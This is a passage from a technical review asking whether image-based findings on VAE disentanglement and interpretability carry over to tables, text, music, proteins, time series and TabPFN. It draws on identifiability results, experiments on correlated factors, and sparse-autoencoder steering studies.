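A computer program drew the dSprites images in every combination of shape, size, rotation and position, so each factor varies independently of the others. In real-world data, such as census records and wine data, attributes depend on each other. An image finding such as the β-VAE's better disentanglement could therefore fail on tables because it holds only for artificial data. Judging whether it does requires explaining why a latent dimension ever matches a single factor, since the VAE's loss contains no term for factors.

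### Why the data cannot determine the factors

Suppose a program draws images from two independent factors a and b, each with a standard normal distribution. The variables u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2 are also independent and standard normal, so a second program could draw exactly the same images, equally often, from u and v. Nobody could tell from the images alone which pair the programmer used. A model whose latent dimensions match u and v, each of which mixes a and b, fits the data as well as one whose dimensions match a and b themselves.

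Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that any two or more independent factors with a probability density can be replaced by infinitely many other sets of variables with the same distribution. In each of these sets, every variable depends on all the original factors. Disentanglement without labels therefore requires assumptions about both the model and the data. It may still succeed in practice when real data has structure that suits the model, but a model whose assumptions suit drawn shapes may fail on bank records.

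Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six VAE methods on seven image datasets with 50 random seeds per setting. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the seed. Settings chosen on one dataset helped little on another. When the researchers picked the best setting for a dataset and retrained with a new seed, the model did at least as well as a randomly selected one 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% when they used the setting on a different image dataset, and to 54.9% when the disentanglement score also changed. A recommended penalty strength that barely transfers between image datasets is unlikely to be a good guide for tables.

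### How a VAE chooses its axes

VAEs do often separate the factors of synthetic images, so something must favour a and b over u and v. Rolínek and colleagues trace this to the encoder's noise, which is independent in each latent dimension. Their argument has four steps:

1. Early in training, each latent dimension becomes either pure noise or precise, with a small spread σᵢ. For the precise dimensions, the noise affects the KL term almost entirely through −Σᵢ ln σᵢ. A given KL budget therefore fixes the product of the spreads.
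2. Let cᵢ be the list of rates at which the outputs change as latent dimension i changes. Noise in that dimension adds about σᵢ²‖cᵢ‖² to the squared error.
3. With the product of the spreads fixed, the total added error is lowest when every dimension contributes equally. This minimum depends only on the product of the lengths ‖cᵢ‖.
4. Rotating the latent space, and adjusting the encoder and decoder to match, leaves the noise-free reconstructions unchanged but alters these lengths. Their product is smallest when the cᵢ are orthogonal, meaning at right angles to each other.

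For example, suppose a decoder turns two latent values, x and y, into three outputs: 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y. Noise with standard deviations σx and σy adds 50σx² + 3σy² to the error, because 4² + 3² + 5² = 50 and 1² + 1² + 1² = 3. If σxσy = 1, the lowest possible value of this added error is 2√(50 × 3), or 24.5. Rotating the latent axes by 45° changes the coefficients to 30.5 and 22.5 and raises the lowest value to 52.4, even though the decoder can still produce the same outputs. With the best rotation, the lowest value is 23.2.

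The preference disappears if the effects are orthogonal and equally strong, because every rotation then gives the same error. Like principal component analysis, a VAE therefore separates sources of variation most reliably when they differ in strength.

Rolínek and colleagues tested this by measuring how far trained decoders were from orthogonality, where 0 means exactly orthogonal. Their models included a β-VAE whose encoder could correlate the noise between dimensions, which removes the proposed cause, and a plain autoencoder, which has neither noise nor a KL term.

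| Model | Distance from orthogonality, dSprites | Disentanglement, dSprites | Distance from orthogonality, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.76 | 0.33 | Not tested |
| Standard VAE | 1.08 | 0.21 | 1.59 |
| β-VAE with correlated noise | 1.73 | 0.12 | 1.93 |
| Plain autoencoder | 1.62 | 0.09 | 1.83 |
| Random decoder | 1.86 | Not applicable | 2.11 |

On dSprites, allowing correlated noise removed most of the β-VAE's disentanglement and left its decoder almost as far from orthogonal as a random decoder. This is good evidence for the mechanism on that dataset. The effect is much weaker on MNIST, whose images are handwritten digits and were not generated by a program from a list of factors.

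The argument doesn't depend on pixels, so a VAE trained on a table should also favour orthogonal directions. Those directions may or may not match factors a person would name, depending on the table. Two factors that change different columns have orthogonal effects. But if age and education both raise income and savings, their effects overlap, and the VAE may instead learn one dimension for general prosperity and another for whatever distinguishes age from education.

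### Benchmark images altered to break the alignment

In *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) tested whether VAEs succeed on the standard benchmarks because the factors happen to lie along the directions that VAEs favour. They proved that the latent dimensions of a linear VAE match the principal components of the data. A nonlinear VAE instead follows the directions in which an image differs from similar images. A small change to every image might therefore rotate the model's axes without changing the factors.

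To find such a change, they trained β-VAEs repeatedly on the original images and kept the most and least disentangled runs, as measured by the mutual information gap. These models encoded the same images along different latent axes. They then trained another network to add a faint pattern to each image, optimised to make the images easier to reconstruct from the entangled model's latent values and harder from the disentangled model's. This network received only the image's factors and compressed them into a single number, so the pattern depended on one combination of factors. No pixel changed by more than 0.1 on dSprites or 0.175 on 3DShapes, on a scale from 0 to 1.

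They then trained new models on the original images, on the altered images, and on images with random noise of the same maximum size. The table gives the average mutual information gap over ten seeds. SlowVAE is a VAE that also uses the order of images in a sequence. PCL (permutation contrastive learning) uses sequences too but isn't a VAE.

| Model | dSprites: original | Altered | Noise | 3DShapes: original | Altered | Noise |
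|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TC-VAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

On 3DShapes, the β-VAE's score fell almost to that of a plain autoencoder (0.06), while random noise did not lower it. PCL's score barely changed, so the factors were still recoverable from the altered images. SlowVAE also uses sequences, but its score fell sharply, so access to sequences alone does not explain PCL's result.

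The evidence from dSprites is weaker. FactorVAE, for example, lost more disentanglement from random noise than from the designed pattern. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that the noise hid weak factors such as rotation. The size of the effect also depends on the measure. The β-VAE's DCI on 3DShapes fell from 0.73 to 0.43, a large drop but not a complete loss. Retuning the penalties helped only at strengths that also shut down necessary latent dimensions.

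The results show that a benchmark can keep all its factors and still lose the property that made VAEs succeed. Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether real data has that property. Because they optimised these patterns to make VAEs fail, the results don't show that VAEs also fail on ordinary data.

A study of colour partly answers this question for photographs. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (Santamaria, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined the VAEs that image generators use to compress pictures. Colours in natural images vary along three roughly uncorrelated axes: brightness and two opponent-colour axes, red–green and blue–yellow. In a VAE trained with only three latent channels, one channel controlled brightness and the other two controlled the opponent colours. A plain autoencoder with three channels divided colour in the same way, and the argument about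 noise cannot explain that result.

The match was looser in VAEs with more channels. In those of Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLUX.2 and three other generators, which have 4 to 32 channels, a single channel usually shifted a mixture of colours, and several channels could have similar effects. Santamaria and colleagues could still recover the three axes by combining channels. So the claim that a factor occupies a few directions in the latent space held for these photographs, but the stronger claim that it occupies a single latent dimension mostly did not. The weaker claim is more likely to hold for tables too.

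### Pixel distances and the jumping square

Michlo, Klein and James (2022) give another explanation in *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement*. They argue that VAEs seem to disentangle because, in standard benchmarks, the pixel distances between images happen to correspond to differences in the factors. Because of the noise, the decoder sometimes receives a latent value that could equally belong to another image. Confusing the two images adds little to the reconstruction loss if their pixels are similar, so training places similar images near each other in the latent space.

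In dSprites, for example, moving a shape further usually changes more pixels. Michlo and colleagues measured the mean squared difference between images that differ in only one factor. It was about 0.06 for horizontal or vertical position, 0.025 for size, 0.021 for shape and 0.017 for rotation, compared with 0.075 for two random images. Burgess and colleagues had earlier found that VAEs that gain capacity gradually during training learn these factors in roughly the same order, starting with position. *Disentangling Granularity* (Chen, Xiang and Wang, 2025) reports a related bias in VAEs designed to keep their latent dimensions independent, which tend to separate simple features rather than complex ones.

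The match can fail when an object moves in steps so large that its old and new positions never overlap. For example, if a chess piece always stands in the middle of a square, moving it by one square changes as many pixels as moving it by seven. Michlo and colleagues used this principle to build a dataset called XYSquares. Each image has 64×64 pixels and contains a red, a green and a blue square, each 8 pixels wide. The six factors are the horizontal and vertical positions of the three squares. Each factor has eight possible values, which gives 262,144 images.

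When one of the squares moves to another position on the grid, 64 colour values change from 1 to 0 and another 64 change from 0 to 1. The image has 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 values, so the mean squared difference is 128/12,288, or 0.0104, whatever the distance or direction of the move. The pixel loss therefore treats the 64 positions of each square as unrelated labels, with no order and no distinction between horizontal and vertical. If the square could move by a single pixel, only 16 values would change and the difference would be 0.0013.

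The researchers trained a β-VAE and Ada-GVAE, a variant that learns from pairs of images that share some factors, with a range of penalties and latent sizes. Both models' best mutual information gap and DCI scores were far lower on XYSquares than on dSprites, 3DShapes and two other benchmarks. The paper plots these scores but doesn't list their values. Changing one latent dimension of a β-VAE had no recognisable effect on the squares. The scores rose when the researchers reduced the grid spacing from eight pixels to one, which made neighbouring positions overlap.

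They also restored disentanglement on the original XYSquares images by changing only the loss:

New loss = L(x, x̂) + α · L(blur(x), blur(x̂))

Here L is the usual reconstruction loss. The blur averages each pixel over a 63×63 area, and α is 3,969. After blurring, even squares on opposite sides of the image overlap, and those closer together overlap more, so the loss reflects distance. The mutual information gap and DCI rose substantially for both models. Since the images stayed the same, the original failure must have come from how the loss compared them. But the researchers chose the blur because they knew that position mattered, which is a form of supervision.

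Pixel distances help determine which images end up close together in the latent space, but they cannot determine its axes, because rotating the space leaves every distance between latent means unchanged. Independent noise helps determine the axes. In Rolínek and colleagues' experiment, a β-VAE with correlated noise lost most of its disentanglement even though it was trained on the same dSprites images as the ordinary one. Michlo and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that the field's focus on the KL penalty is misplaced.

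Categorical columns in a table resemble the jumping square. If a table stores education as one indicator per level, any two levels differ in two indicators, so primary school is as far from secondary school as from a doctorate. Standardising the indicators moves rare levels further from the others but does not restore the order of the levels. A researcher could instead use columns such as "at least secondary school" and "at least a degree". The squared distance between two people is then the number of levels they are apart. If an image finding fails with ordinary indicators but holds with these columns, the encoding caused the failure. Categories without an order, such as marital status, cannot be encoded this way.

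### Correlated factors

Correlation between factors is different from correlation between pixels. Neighbouring dSprites pixels are correlated because each factor affects many of them, but the factors themselves are independent. In a census, the underlying attributes are correlated, as age is with marital status, and so are the attributes of faces in CelebA.

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) give the example of height and foot length, which are correlated, in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*. A VAE draws its latent dimensions independently, so a model that encoded height in one and foot length in another would generate too many tall people with small feet. Träuble and colleagues proved that when factors are correlated, a model with independent latent dimensions can match the data perfectly only if it mixes the factors in those dimensions.

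A simple example shows how much keeping correlated factors separate adds to a VAE's loss. Suppose height and foot length are normally distributed with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the VAE encodes them with little noise. It could use one dimension for each, or one for their sum (overall size) and one for their difference (proportions). If the reconstructions are equally accurate, encoding height and foot length separately makes the KL term larger by −½ ln(1 − 0.8²), or 0.51. This adds 0.51 to the loss at β = 1 and 2.04 at β = 4. Raising β, which helps to separate independent factors, therefore also increases the pressure to mix correlated ones.

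To measure the effect, Träuble and colleagues sampled images from standard benchmarks so that one pair of factors was correlated. They trained 180 models for each setting, covering six VAE methods. The table gives an entanglement score, which is higher when two factors are harder to separate in the latent dimensions.

| Correlated pair | Strong correlation | Medium | Weak | None | Typical score of other pairs |
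|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DShapes: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
| dSprites: rotation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: two movements of a robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |

Entanglement increases with correlation on all three datasets, but the increase is large only on 3DShapes. In the 3DShapes model with the best DCI under strong correlation, one latent dimension changed size and angle together along their main trend, and another captured deviations from that trend, as in the sum-and-difference example. This mixing was not visible in scores averaged over all factors, so a model can have a good overall DCI even when two factors are entangled.

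A small amount of extra information helped. Träuble and colleagues used 100 labelled images to correct the two mixed dimensions after training, which reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differed in one factor often gave a perfect DCI, even under strong correlation. A table with repeated records of the same people over time could supply roughly similar pairs if only a few of each person's attributes change between records.

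Other researchers replace independence with a weaker assumption. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) proposes a penalty designed to require only that all combinations of factor values can occur, not that they occur as often as independence implies. In experiments with more than 20,000 models, the penalty improved DCI by up to 61% over standard methods. In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) proved that even dependent factors can be recovered without labels if their effects on the data are orthogonal, all combinations can occur, and some technical conditions hold. This result is compatible with Locatello and colleagues' impossibility theorem, because orthogonality is the kind of assumption the theorem shows is needed, although Simon and colleagues present their result as a challenge to it.

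Real tables may violate both assumptions. Some combinations of attributes, such as being 17 and having a doctorate, rarely occur, and many attributes affect the same columns.

### Separating synthetic origin from modality

The only image dataset in Roy and colleagues' 2026 comparison, dSprites, is also the only synthetic one, and all four tables contain real records. The difference between synthetic and real data could therefore account for anywhere from none to all of the modularity gap.

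The image results make it plausible that a substantial share of the finding depends on how the benchmark images were made. In the 2025 study, the β-VAE had a higher DCI than the standard VAE on dSprites and 3DShapes but a lower one on CelebA's real faces. Correlation between factors is probably not the only cause of the lower score, because the β-VAE also did worse on SmallNORB, which contains photographs of toys whose factors vary independently. Michlo and colleagues found that changing the lighting in SmallNORB altered the pixels almost as much as choosing another random image (0.0531 against 0.0535), while changing the camera's elevation altered them by only 0.0034. A strong KL penalty could suppress factors that change the pixels so little, even if they are independent.

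A proper control would vary modality and correlation separately:

| | Independent factors | Correlated factors |
|---|---|---|
| Images | dSprites in its usual form | dSprites sampled so that size and position are correlated |
| Tables | Rows generated from five independent factors | Rows from the same generator, with two factors correlated |

The table generator could be a fixed formula that turns the five factors into 23 columns, some of them categorical. Because the factors are known, the researcher could compute DCI for all four datasets and perturb the factors directly instead of perturbing pixels or columns. The factors should have the same distribution in both modalities. The models should also have similar reconstruction errors, and the strongest principal components should be equally large relative to β.

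Suppose modularity were 0.125 for independent images and 0.100 for correlated images, and 0.120 for independent tables and 0.092 for correlated tables. Correlation would then lower modularity by 0.025 for images and 0.028 for tables, while switching from images to tables would lower it by only 0.005 to 0.008. Most of the gap between independent images and correlated tables would come from correlation. If modularity instead stayed near 0.125 for both kinds of image and near 0.092 for both kinds of table, the cause of the gap would be modality or another property of the generated tables.

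Real data also contains measurement errors, rare categories and unrecorded causes. Adding CelebA and a real table to the comparison would show whether these affect the finding in addition to correlation. A researcher can make a real table more like a benchmark by sampling its rows so that two columns, such as age group and marital status, become independent. This works only if every combination of their values occurs often enough, and it leaves the remaining columns correlated.

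## Repeating image findings in text, sound, proteins, time series and tables

Most of the evidence from outside images comes from simpler experiments, in which researchers apply a model or method that worked on images to one other kind of data. These experiments give a first indication of which findings still hold, but they seldom isolate the effect of the data, so they rarely explain why a finding failed.

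### Disentangling VAEs trained on sentences

Zhang, Prokhorov and Shareghi (2021), in *Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement of Text*, came closest to repeating the image VAE studies. They took VAEs developed for images and trained them on two sets of sentences that a program had generated from known factors. The YNOC set contains sentences about people's jobs, such as "in 1995, Anna was a baker in Rome". Its factors are year (10 values), name (40), occupation (20) and city (30), which produce 720,000 sentences when combined with three sentence templates. The POS set combines nouns, verbs and other parts of speech in 295 grammatical patterns without regard to meaning, and some factors are absent from some sentences.

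The encoder and decoder were LSTMs, networks that process a sentence one word at a time. Two models are new here. CCI-VAE holds the KL term at a chosen target, and MAT-VAE also pushes the latent values towards a distribution with many zeros. The researchers computed six disentanglement scores and counted how often each model ranked in the top three, for a total of 18 places per dataset. The table shows results for some of the models, averaged over five runs.

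| Model | KL, YNOC | Active dimensions, YNOC (of 4) | KL, POS | Active dimensions, POS (of 8) | Top-three places, YNOC / POS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | None | 4.0 | None | 8.0 | 1 / 3 |
| Standard VAE | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0 / 3 |
| β-VAE, β = 0.8 | 1.39 | 1.0 | 5.61 | 1.8 | 1 / 1 |
| β-VAE, β = 0.2 | 4.25 | 1.0 | 11.19 | 2.8 | 3 / 3 |
| CCI-VAE, target 10 | 10.00 | 3.4 | 10.01 | 4.0 | 2 / 1 |
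| MAT-VAE, β = 0.01 | 15.38 | 3.2 | 45.48 | 8.0 | 7 / 1 |

The standard VAE collapsed on both datasets. Image researchers raise β above 1 to improve disentanglement, but here β had to be below 1 for the model to use its latent dimensions at all.

The cause is probably the decoder rather than the text. An LSTM decoder predicts each word from the words before it, so it can learn the whole distribution of sentences without using the latent dimensions. If it does, its reconstruction loss equals the entropy of the data, which for 720,000 equally likely sentences is ln 720,000, or 13.49. The collapsed VAE's loss on YNOC was 13.48, so its decoder had learned essentially the whole distribution. As with an unrelated yes-or-no question in a table, using the latent dimensions can therefore at best match the total loss of ignoring them at β = 1. The β-VAE trained at β = 0.2 had a reconstruction loss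 of 9.72 and a KL term of 4.25, for a total of 13.97, more than the collapsed model's. With the KL term weighted by 0.2, the total is 10.57, so using the latent dimensions lowers the loss.

The image VAEs have no such alternative because their decoders output all pixels at once. Without latent information, the best they can do is output the average picture. An image VAE that generated each pixel from the previous ones would be prone to collapse for the same reason as a text VAE. Posterior collapse in text VAEs is therefore weak evidence about text itself, although there are good reasons to generate sentences word by word.

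Avoiding collapse did not produce one factor per dimension. A MAT-VAE with β = 0.1 had only one active dimension on YNOC and a reconstruction loss of 9.49. That dimension must have carried at least 13.49 − 9.49 = 4.0 nats of information. The most informative single factor, the name, contains only ln 40 ≈ 3.7 nats, so the dimension probably mixed at least two factors.

Zhang and colleagues found no clearly superior model, because scores varied so much between runs. Locatello and colleagues had found the same for images, so this result carries over to text. The rankings also differed between the two sets of sentences. The MAT-VAE with β = 0.01 took seven of the 18 top places on YNOC but one on POS. The standard VAE took three on POS, although it had transmitted almost nothing, which suggests that some of these places reflect noise in the scores.

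Another test used strings of four symbols, each with 20 possible values, such as "A9 B17 C13 D3". The researchers moved the latent values gradually from those of one string to those of another and decoded the results. With an ideal representation, all four symbols changed. In the published examples, the β-VAE that scored best on one disentanglement measure changed only the first symbol, and the MAT-VAE that scored best on another changed only the first two. A model can therefore score best on a disentanglement measure and still give little control over what it generates.

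### A dimension that predicts sentiment but does not control it

Xu, Cheung and Cao (2019), in *On Variational Learning of Controllable Representations for Text without Supervision*, found a similar gap in a VAE trained on restaurant reviews. The model had 80 latent dimensions and a β of 0.35, and its encoder received extra training to prevent collapse. One dimension alone predicted whether a review was positive with about 75% accuracy, while the others were close to chance, so by the standard of a probe the model had learned a sentiment dimension without labels.

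They then tried to reverse the sentiment by moving that dimension. A shift of one standard deviation usually left a negative review negative. Moving the dimension to the most extreme value in the training data reversed the sentiment but lost the review's content. For example, a complaint about a pizza without toppings became praise for the service and for food that was "top notch in charlotte".

Xu, Cheung and Cao attribute the problem to gaps in the latent space. A decoder learns to handle only the latent values that the encoder produces. If these form separate clusters, changing one dimension can produce a value between clusters, which the decoder hasn't learned to handle. The researchers estimated how common latent values were in the training data and found that shifted values were rarer than the originals, especially after larger shifts. They also found that the common values formed a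 single connected region in a β-VAE trained on images, but many disconnected regions in the text model.

This matters for causal effect strength (CES), which depends on moving latent dimensions over a wide range. If that range crosses gaps, a high CES may mean only that the decoder produces unrelated text there. In any modality, it is useful to measure how common the shifted values are, as this study did. A table with many categories could also have clusters separated by gaps, though nobody has shown this for the table VAEs in Roy and colleagues' comparison.

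The same researchers fixed the problem by confining part of the latent space to a region that training fills without gaps. Their model could then change a text's sentiment while keeping its content. The failure was therefore specific to ordinary text VAEs, not to text in general.

### Sparse autoencoders in diffusion language models

Diffusion language models work more like image generators than other language models do. They start with a sequence of masked words and fill it in over many steps, working on all positions in parallel. The noise differs from image noise because each word is either hidden or visible.

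In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 features on two such models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. To adapt the method to these models, they trained separate autoencoders on the masked and visible positions, and they steered the output by strengthening a feature at every denoising step. For comparison, they trained matching autoencoders on Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B, which generate text one word at a time.

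Their steering score is the gain in the intended concept plus 0.3 times the change in fluency, which is usually negative. The table compares Qwen with the better of Dream's two autoencoders at each layer.

| Layer | 1 | 5 | 10 | 14 | 23 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.15 | −0.02 |
| Dream-7B | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

Steering worked better in Dream at five of the six layers. Part of the advantage may come from repetition, because the researchers intervened in Dream 30 times per text. Even so, the result agrees with Surkov and colleagues' finding that sparse features can control an image generator. Autoencoders trained on a base model also remained usable on its instruction-tuned version, much as the image autoencoders transferred between a model and its distilled version. For both text and images, researchers showed this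 transfer only between closely related models.

Replacing early activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction sometimes improved the diffusion models' predictions, but in ordinary language models it nearly always made predictions worse. Scores based on how little an autoencoder damages the model are therefore not directly comparable between the two model types.

### When and where text diffusion models form content

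During denoising, an image generator shifts from relying on the prompt to relying on the partly formed picture. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) looked for such stages in text. They trained sparse autoencoders on four diffusion language models and recorded when features associated with topic, sentiment or style became active.

The general claim that timing matters recurs in text, where features also form in stages, but the order and schedule of those stages depend on the model. In MDLM, a model with 124 million parameters, topic features reached half of their final growth after 2% of the denoising steps and sentiment features after 23%. In LLaDA, about 72% of the growth in sentiment features fell in the first eighth of the process, compared with 27% to 35% for topic and style. In Dream, all three formed in the last quarter, which the researchers attribute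 to Dream having started as a model that wrote one word at a time.

Two of the four models, MDLM and SEDD, share an architecture and training data but have different training objectives. Their features were nearly unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.08 on a scale where 1 is identical. MDLM's features were closer to those of Dream (0.23) and LLaDA (0.15), which have a similar objective but different architectures and are about 60 times larger. Changing the objective can therefore alter a model's features even when the data stay the same, so differences between image and text models are hard to attribute to the data alone.

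The comparison between facts in language models and visual knowledge in image generators is also confounded. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) helps by applying causal tracing, the activation patching method used on Stable Diffusion, to LLaDA and then to Dream with 432 test cases. In both models, the words naming the subject had strong effects in the early layers. The words naming the relation mattered around layers 18 to 23 in Dream, and the masked positions mattered only in the last few layers.

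These models learn by removing noise, as image generators do, yet their recall of facts follows a clear order by layer and word. Denoising itself therefore doesn't seem to spread knowledge through a network. Causal tracing found knowledge spread widely through Stable Diffusion's U-Net, but this more likely comes from the architecture, the images, or the different kind of noise.

### Layers that control music

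Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues (2026), in *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering*, repeated the search for controlling layers in three generators that turn text into music. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "violin" and "trumpet", or a male and a female voice. They generated music from one prompt but gave a single cross-attention layer the information from the other, then measured how well the result matched the new concept:

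Impact = (score with one layer changed − score with none changed) / (score with all changed − score with none changed)

For example, suppose music generated from the trumpet prompt has a similarity of 0.2 to the word "violin", and music from the violin prompt has 0.5. If giving one layer the violin prompt raises the similarity from 0.2 to 0.35, that layer's impact is 0.15/0.3 = 0.5. The researchers averaged the impact over instruments, genres, moods, tempos and voices, with up to 2,048 generated pieces per concept, and selected the layers that averaged at least 0.10.

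| Model | Architecture | Selected cross-attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| AudioLDM2 | U-Net | 45 to 51, of 64 |
| Stable Audio Open | Diffusion transformer | 12 to 14, of 24 |
| Ace-Step | Transformer | 7 and 8, of 24 |

The method also worked for music, and the general finding that a few layers control recognisable properties of the output held too. Steering only the selected layers changed the intended property with less damage to the rest of the music than steering all layers did, and a listening test supported this.

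Staniszewski and colleagues contrast their models, in which the same layers controlled many concepts, with image generators, in which earlier work had found mostly separate layers for different kinds of concept. The evidence for this contrast is weaker than for the localisation itself. They selected layers by average impact across concepts, which can hide specialisation. A layer with an impact of 0.6 on one concept in five and 0 on the others would average 0.12 and still be selected. The image results are also mixed. Basu and colleagues found that control of style and of objects started at the same layer in Stable Diffusion 2.1, but 30 layers apart in SD-XL.

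The interventions also differed. Basu and colleagues used LocoGen, which finds layers the model needs to produce a concept, while the music study's test finds layers that are enough to add one. Running both tests on image and music generators would show how much of the contrast remains.

### Sparse features in music models

In *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (2025), Singh, Cherep and Maes trained sparse autoencoders on MusicGen, a transformer that generates music as a sequence of short sound tokens. Each token lasts about 20 milliseconds, which is too short for a listener to recognise anything, so they averaged each feature's activation over clips of about ten seconds and described the feature by the ten clips that activated it most.

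Checking features by ear is slow. Listening to ten clips for each of 655 features, about 1% of those in one large autoencoder, would take an estimated 18 hours. Software proposed the labels instead, and people then judged a sample. Listeners were more confident in labels from trained audio classifiers (3.96 out of 5) than in those from a general multimodal model (3.19).

Some features matched familiar categories, such as Baroque harpsichord or taiko drums. Others had no standard name, including one that responded to a single sustained note on any instrument. After the researchers discarded features that were active in fewer than 1% or more than 25% of clips, 4,697 remained across all the autoencoders. Most came from the larger of two MusicGen models. Autoencoders trained on the smaller model rarely had more than a few dozen each. Xu and colleagues' autoencoders for image transformers also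 had few features that were active often enough to interpret.

Steering with 268 of the 1,071 features tested, or 25%, moved the music closer to the clips that had activated those features. The researchers call this proportion modest, and they did not compare it with the proportion for random directions. They did include random steering in a listening test, in which ten people heard an example of the intended concept and chose which of three generated clips matched it. The listeners chose the steered clip in 66 of 100 trials, and the unsteered and randomly steered clips in 17 each. This test used only the 50 features that had steered best, so it shows that some features control the music, as some do in image generators, but is little evidence about the typical feature.

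In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the latent values of the autoencoder inside DiffRhythm, a text-to-music model. They then used linear maps to relate the resulting features to pitch, loudness and timbre. DiffRhythm's autoencoder is the nearest counterpart to an image VAE in the study, but the approach also worked on two audio models with discrete codes, EnCodec and WavTokenizer. It relates features to measured sound properties without making small changes to a code, so it avoids the problem that made CES misleading for the VQ-VAE. Like the colour study of image VAEs, the results support the claim that combinations of latent dimensions encode recognisable properties, but they do not show that single dimensions do.

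### Proteins and DNA

Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids much as text models learn from words. Singh and colleagues summarise two studies in which Simon and Zou (2024) and Gujral and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on one such model, ESM-2. Both groups found thousands of features, many of which matched known biological concepts, while others appeared to be new. These results broadly agree with those from images and music.

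Matching a feature to a biological concept works like the first phase of GAN dissection, with database annotations in place of a segmentation network. Suppose a feature is active at 50 positions in a set of proteins, the database marks 80 positions as binding sites, and 40 positions are in both. Then 80% of the positions where the feature is active are binding sites, and the feature is active at half of all the binding sites. The score used for GANs, the overlap divided by the combined area, would be 40/90, or 0.44.

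Comparing 10,000 features with 400 types of annotation gives four million pairs, and the best pair will look good by chance even if the features mean nothing. A researcher should therefore choose the pairs on some proteins and test them on others, preferably from different families, because related proteins share much of their sequence. Single neurons and an untrained network are useful baselines.

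A feature that matches no annotation is also hard to interpret. It could represent unknown biology, a known property that nobody has annotated, or nothing of interest. The same applies to DNA models such as Evo 2, where the annotations come from genome databases that mark the positions of genes and other elements. In both cases, a causal claim requires changing the feature and testing the sequences the model then produces.

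### Time series

The main study of time series is by Wiliński and colleagues (2025), who examined large pretrained models. According to *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (Gupta, Sethi and Kumar, 2026), the team compared layers using centred kernel alignment, a score that is high when two layers arrange the same inputs similarly. The team also found directions in the activations that correspond to trend and seasonality, and used them to steer the models.

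Steering by adding a direction to the activations had already worked for language and images, so this is another case of a method carrying over. Trend and seasonality are easy to test because a plot shows whether a forecast slopes upwards or repeats every twelve months. But both are properties of the whole series, so success with them doesn't establish whether a model has a comparable direction for something local, such as a single spike, which would be a closer parallel to an object in a picture.

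The summary describes the representations as disentangled, but finding a direction that changes the trend doesn't fully support that description. The direction may combine hundreds of activations, and other directions may also affect the trend.

### What TabPFN computes from a table

Recent work on tables has concentrated on TabPFN, a transformer trained on a large number of artificial tables. Given a table of labelled rows and a new row, it predicts the new row's label in one pass, without further training. Unlike a VAE, TabPFN has no latent dimensions under a KL penalty, so these studies test whether interpretability methods work on tables but don't test the findings about VAEs.

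Gupta, Sethi and Kumar gave version 2 of TabPFN tables in which the label followed the formula z = a·b + c, and used linear probes to try to read the product a·b from its activations. They could read it accurately in the middle layers, but less so towards the final layers. They conclude that the model computes the product before adding c, as a person would.

The probes do not establish that order. They could already read the answer z and the input c at layer 5, but the main probe's accuracy for the product rose sharply only at layer 6. Since a·b = z − c, a linear probe can recover the product from any layer that contains both z and c, even if the model never computed it as a separate step. Testing the order would require changing the activations that represent a·b and checking whether the answer changes to match.

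A related experiment tested whether a probe could read the coefficients of a linear formula from TabPFN's activations. Probing failed when the activations came from many separate tables, each with its own coefficients, but worked when the researchers merged the data into one table and added a column identifying the formula. They suggest that the successful probe merely recognised which formula applied, and that TabPFN encodes coefficients differently for each table.

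That conclusion doesn't extend to everything TabPFN infers from a table. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) gave seven models of this family data that followed a wave, then probed the models for the wave's frequency. In all seven, a single linear probe worked across tables and explained at least 95% of the variance. An untrained copy of one of the models gave only 18%, so training had produced the encoding.

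They also tested causation by copying activations from one table's run into another's, using a small model trained only on data from decision trees. Copying along the 16 of 192 directions most strongly related to frequency produced 68% of the effect of replacing the table, compared with 6% for 16 random directions. The encoding did not depend on training on waves, since the model's training data contained none. This is the most thorough test of a method on tabular models because it combines probes, untrained controls and interventions.

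### Locating computation in TabPFN

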